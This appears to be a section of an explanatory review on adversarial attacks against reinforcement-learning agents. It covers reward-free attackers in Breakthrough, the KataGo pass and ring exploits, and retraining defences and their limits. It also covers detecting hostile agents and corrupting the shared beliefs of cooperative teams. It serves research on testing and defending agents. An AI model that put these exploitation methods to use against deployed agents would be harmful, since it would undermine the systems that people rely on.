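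The first two limitations matter a great deal for autonomous vehicles and delivery drones, which Fujimoto and colleagues gave as their motivation. Someone watching a drone does not know everything its sensors detect. Counting the victim's moves separately for each exact situation would also help little on a real street, where the same situation would almost never recur.

Lacking a theory, the authors speculated that the Breakthrough victim's entropy tends to be high when its value is low. They had the victim's network and could have checked this by calculating both numbers for any board, but they did not report how closely the two were related.

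## What defences did the authors propose, and do they work?

Fujimoto and colleagues suggested three defences at the end of the December paper but tested none of them. Developers could train attackers like those in the paper and test an agent against them before deploying it for an important task, because an agent that loses in testing might also fail in the real world. They could let the agent keep learning after deployment, so that an attacker's observations go out of date. They could also train several policies with different algorithms and switch among them, because the paper's attackers had only one policy to study. The paper mentions detecting hostile behavior only as a subject for future research.

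### The authors' safety lessons

The PNNL team concluded that keeping an agent's rewards secret does not protect it if an attacker can watch what it does. The Breakthrough result supports this, since the attacker won nearly every game after learning from recorded moves. But that attacker also played against the victim, both throughout the exploration phase and while collecting data, which a stranger watching a delivery drone could not easily do. Limiting how often outsiders can interact with an agent might therefore help even when its behavior is public. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suggested such a limit for agents that people use through an online service.

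The authors also argued that an attacker can do harm without winning. Under their definition, a reward-free attack either lowers the victim's expected returns or increases "negative side-effects". That term comes from a 2016 paper on AI safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, where it means damage an agent does to its surroundings because its reward function ignores them, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

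A longer board game doesn't fit this description well. The victim suffers the delay rather than causing it, and the delay lowers the victim's returns because of discounting. Game length is a reasonable stand-in for harms such as late deliveries and drained batteries, but it can't represent an injury to a bystander, because a board game has no bystanders. A better test would measure safety separately from task success, as *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does with its safety cost.

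### Hostile opponents as a test

The best evidence for testing agents with hostile opponents comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like the PNNL attackers, their attackers faced a fixed victim, but they were not reward-free because they learned from the results of games. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

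The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

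They trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo normally searches possible continuations before it moves, and researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it considers. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97 percent of games to this attacker, which human amateurs can beat. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before, so ordinary use had not been an adequate test.

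The February paper's value-minimizing antagonist probably would not have found the ring attack as easily. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 percent until late in the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. An antagonist rewarded for lowering this estimate would get almost no reward while it set up the capture. It would have to learn from the sudden drop at the end, much as an ordinary attacker learns from a win. A value-minimizing antagonist is probably most useful for finding positions that the victim already rates as bad.

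Developers who test their own agent have access to its rewards, so they have no reason to rely only on attackers that lack them. Reward-free attackers could still be a useful addition, since one beat the Breakthrough victim far more often than agents that learned from real rewards did.

Some newer tests do not train an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a trained policy does badly. It works with many kinds of agent and needs no training of its own.

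*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents a method for finding teams that fail without any interference. Teammates that learned from a shared reward should expect about the same total reward from the same situation. If one expects 100 and another expects 20, they may be about to work against each other. The method compares these estimates at the start of an episode and runs the test only if they differ by more than a set amount. In most configurations of four simulated environments, including the landmark task that the PNNL team used, it exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic search. It cannot detect disagreements that arise later in an episode, and it needs access to the agents' value estimates.

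### Repairing the weaknesses

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

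Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's continued practice on ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

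| Defense | Victim's visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91 percent of its games used a new trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. All the others in the table used some form of ring. People find these rings similar and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not reliably apply what it learned about one ring to another.

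During the nine rounds, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95 percent of games if it searched enough. A separate attacker, developed with less than 5 percent of the computing power that had gone into the victim, then won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the retraining made attacks harder. However, in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that stopping any one known attack takes little computing power and that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully.

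Go should be fairly easy to defend. Each player has a limited set of legal moves, and KataGo was already far better than any human. The December victims lacked KataGo's skill, so there is little reason to expect that one round of tests and repairs would have made them safe.

Results outside Go have been similar. Peng and colleagues found that simple retraining did not protect well against their attackers. They also tried PATROL, a more elaborate form of retraining, which worked when one attacker faced one victim in a game with directly opposed interests and the defender knew about the attacker in advance. CAMP, a defense against tampering with an agent's surroundings, had no effect on attackers that only acted in the shared world.

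In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defenses for simulated robots over eight generations. In a test with a walking humanoid, the attackers began to target the new defense itself in the fifth and sixth generations. The researchers ran this experiment only once, so it is unclear how often attackers would do this.

### Agents that keep learning

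The Go experiments do not fully test the advice never to keep an agent static, because each new attacker trained against a frozen copy of the program. Tseng and colleagues suggested updating a victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it, but did not try this.

A changing victim would make the PNNL attack harder, since a record of a million old moves may not predict the next one well. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* gives this idea some theoretical support by proving that an agent cannot learn efficiently in general if its opponent's strategy changes over time or depends on an unlimited memory of past play. The proof applies to worst cases, and it also works against the defender, because a victim that keeps learning may face an attacker that does the same.

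Continued learning conflicts with testing before deployment, which is why Gleave's group considered frozen victims realistic. A learning victim is also open to attacks that cannot affect a frozen one. The December paper cites research in which attackers tampered with an agent's rewards to teach it a harmful policy.

Dowling and colleagues had planned to study a more basic problem, whether learning agents settle into stable behavior when one of them is hostile. A small example shows why they might not. Suppose one agent chooses a number x and receives a reward of xy, while an antagonist chooses y and receives −xy. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its own number in the direction that increases its reward:

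x ← x + ηy

y ← y − ηx

Here η is the step size, and both agents adjust at the same time. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the two choices spiral slowly outward from zero and never settle. If each agent also received a large enough penalty for choosing numbers far from zero, the choices would spiral inward instead.

Mathematicians can predict which of these will happen from the *Jacobian*, a table that here shows how each agent's adjustment responds to a small change in each agent's choice. The hypothesis was that the Jacobian also predicts whether policies settle in games with several states. Dowling and colleagues planned to use five agents, a mix of antagonists, victims and neutral agents, with rewards about as simple as those above. They would vary the Jacobian, how actions changed the state, and whether the agents had exact, noisy or no information about one another's actions.

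The study was pre-registered, which means that reviewers judge a plan before the researchers have any results, as NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* explains. The workshop accepted the plan, and Dowling and colleagues announced that results were "forthcoming in PMLR", a series of conference proceedings. But PMLR's volume for the workshop, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, does not include the study, and the results do not seem to have appeared. Even clear results would only partly have shown whether continued learning is a good defence, since a victim whose behavior never settles is hard to predict but may also play badly.

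### Several policies or several opponents

Czempin and Gleave trained a single agent against many opponents, hoping to prepare it for attackers it had never met. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a light beam, attackers needed almost twice as much training to outperform an agent that had faced 80 opponents as to outperform one trained by self-play. The defense multiplied the total training by 81, because each opponent trained for as long as the agent did. Attackers that continued to train eventually outperformed the defended agents on average.

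In Simple Push, a game between two moving points, training against two opponents worked about as well as training against 16. The attack had failed completely in the ordinary version of this game, which fits Gleave's suspicion that very simple environments give an attacker too little to exploit. It succeeded only after the researchers let the players send each other signals that had no effect on the game.

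The PNNL researchers propose varying the victim's policy instead of its opponents. The Go studies offer some support for this. The ring attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Switching to an unfamiliar policy would probably defeat an attacker that had no chance to adapt to it.

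But different policies can have the same weakness. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and used the ring attack to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without help from a computer. The vision transformer had the weakness too. Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play, which all of these programs used, was the cause, so the PNNL team's advice to use different learning algorithms is sensible.

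An attacker could also train against the whole collection of policies. If the switching rule stays the same, the victim is still fixed, although its moves are harder to predict. Random switching could even help the attacker that learns from the victim's entropy. That attacker gets no useful signal from a single greedy victim, but if the victim switches among greedy policies that disagree, its moves will vary and the attacker will have some entropy to measure.

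### Spotting an attacker

Researchers have since worked on detection, which the December paper left for later. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector that averages the internal activity of agents known to behave normally, then measures how far each agent departs from that average. This could suit a company that runs every agent in a system, but it wouldn't help against the attacker the PNNL team had in mind, because that agent belongs to somebody else.

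*Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) comes closer to that situation by testing whether a large language model can recognize hostile team members from their behavior, without information about the task. This would be much harder in a competitive game, where blocking an opponent's pieces is both hostile and normal. A victim could instead watch for a fall in its own value estimate, but KataGo's misplaced confidence shows that this warning may come too late.

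### Attacks on cooperation

When an attacker joins a team, as in the cooperative navigation test, the methods that taught the team to cooperate may give the attacker another way to do harm. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) argued this about three such methods in a preliminary draft, *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*.

In one method, agents keep shared beliefs about what each privately knows, and an attacker could corrupt those beliefs. In another, each member of a large group learns from the group's average observation or action. Small changes to many members could shift that average without drawing attention to any one member, but the average can't move more than the largest individual change. The third is used to analyze situations where agents do better by cooperating but each is tempted to be selfish. An attacker could make the others seem selfish so that its victim stops cooperating.

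Fujimoto and Pedersen tested only the attack on beliefs. In their game, Trade Comm, two players each receive one of 12 items and send each other one signal. Both then privately request a trade, and they earn a point each if both requests match the items they hold. After about 1,000 training episodes, nearly all the normal groups played optimally. Groups with corrupted beliefs played optimally much less often, and larger changes to the beliefs generally did more damage.

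The attack required far more access than the December attackers had, because it used the inner workings of the victims' policy and altered their beliefs during training. It also changed those beliefs, which were numbers between 0 and 1, by large amounts (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7). A player with no idea which of the 12 items its partner held would give each a probability of about 0.08, so even the smallest change was more than three times that.

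Fujimoto returned to the subject in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022), which is about agents that must cooperate with partners they have not trained with. The paper proposes that researchers in this field should always allow for the possibility of a hostile partner. Attacks are harder to detect in this setting than in a team that has trained together, because an agent that learns to work with strangers has less reason to treat unfamiliar behavior as a sign of an attack.
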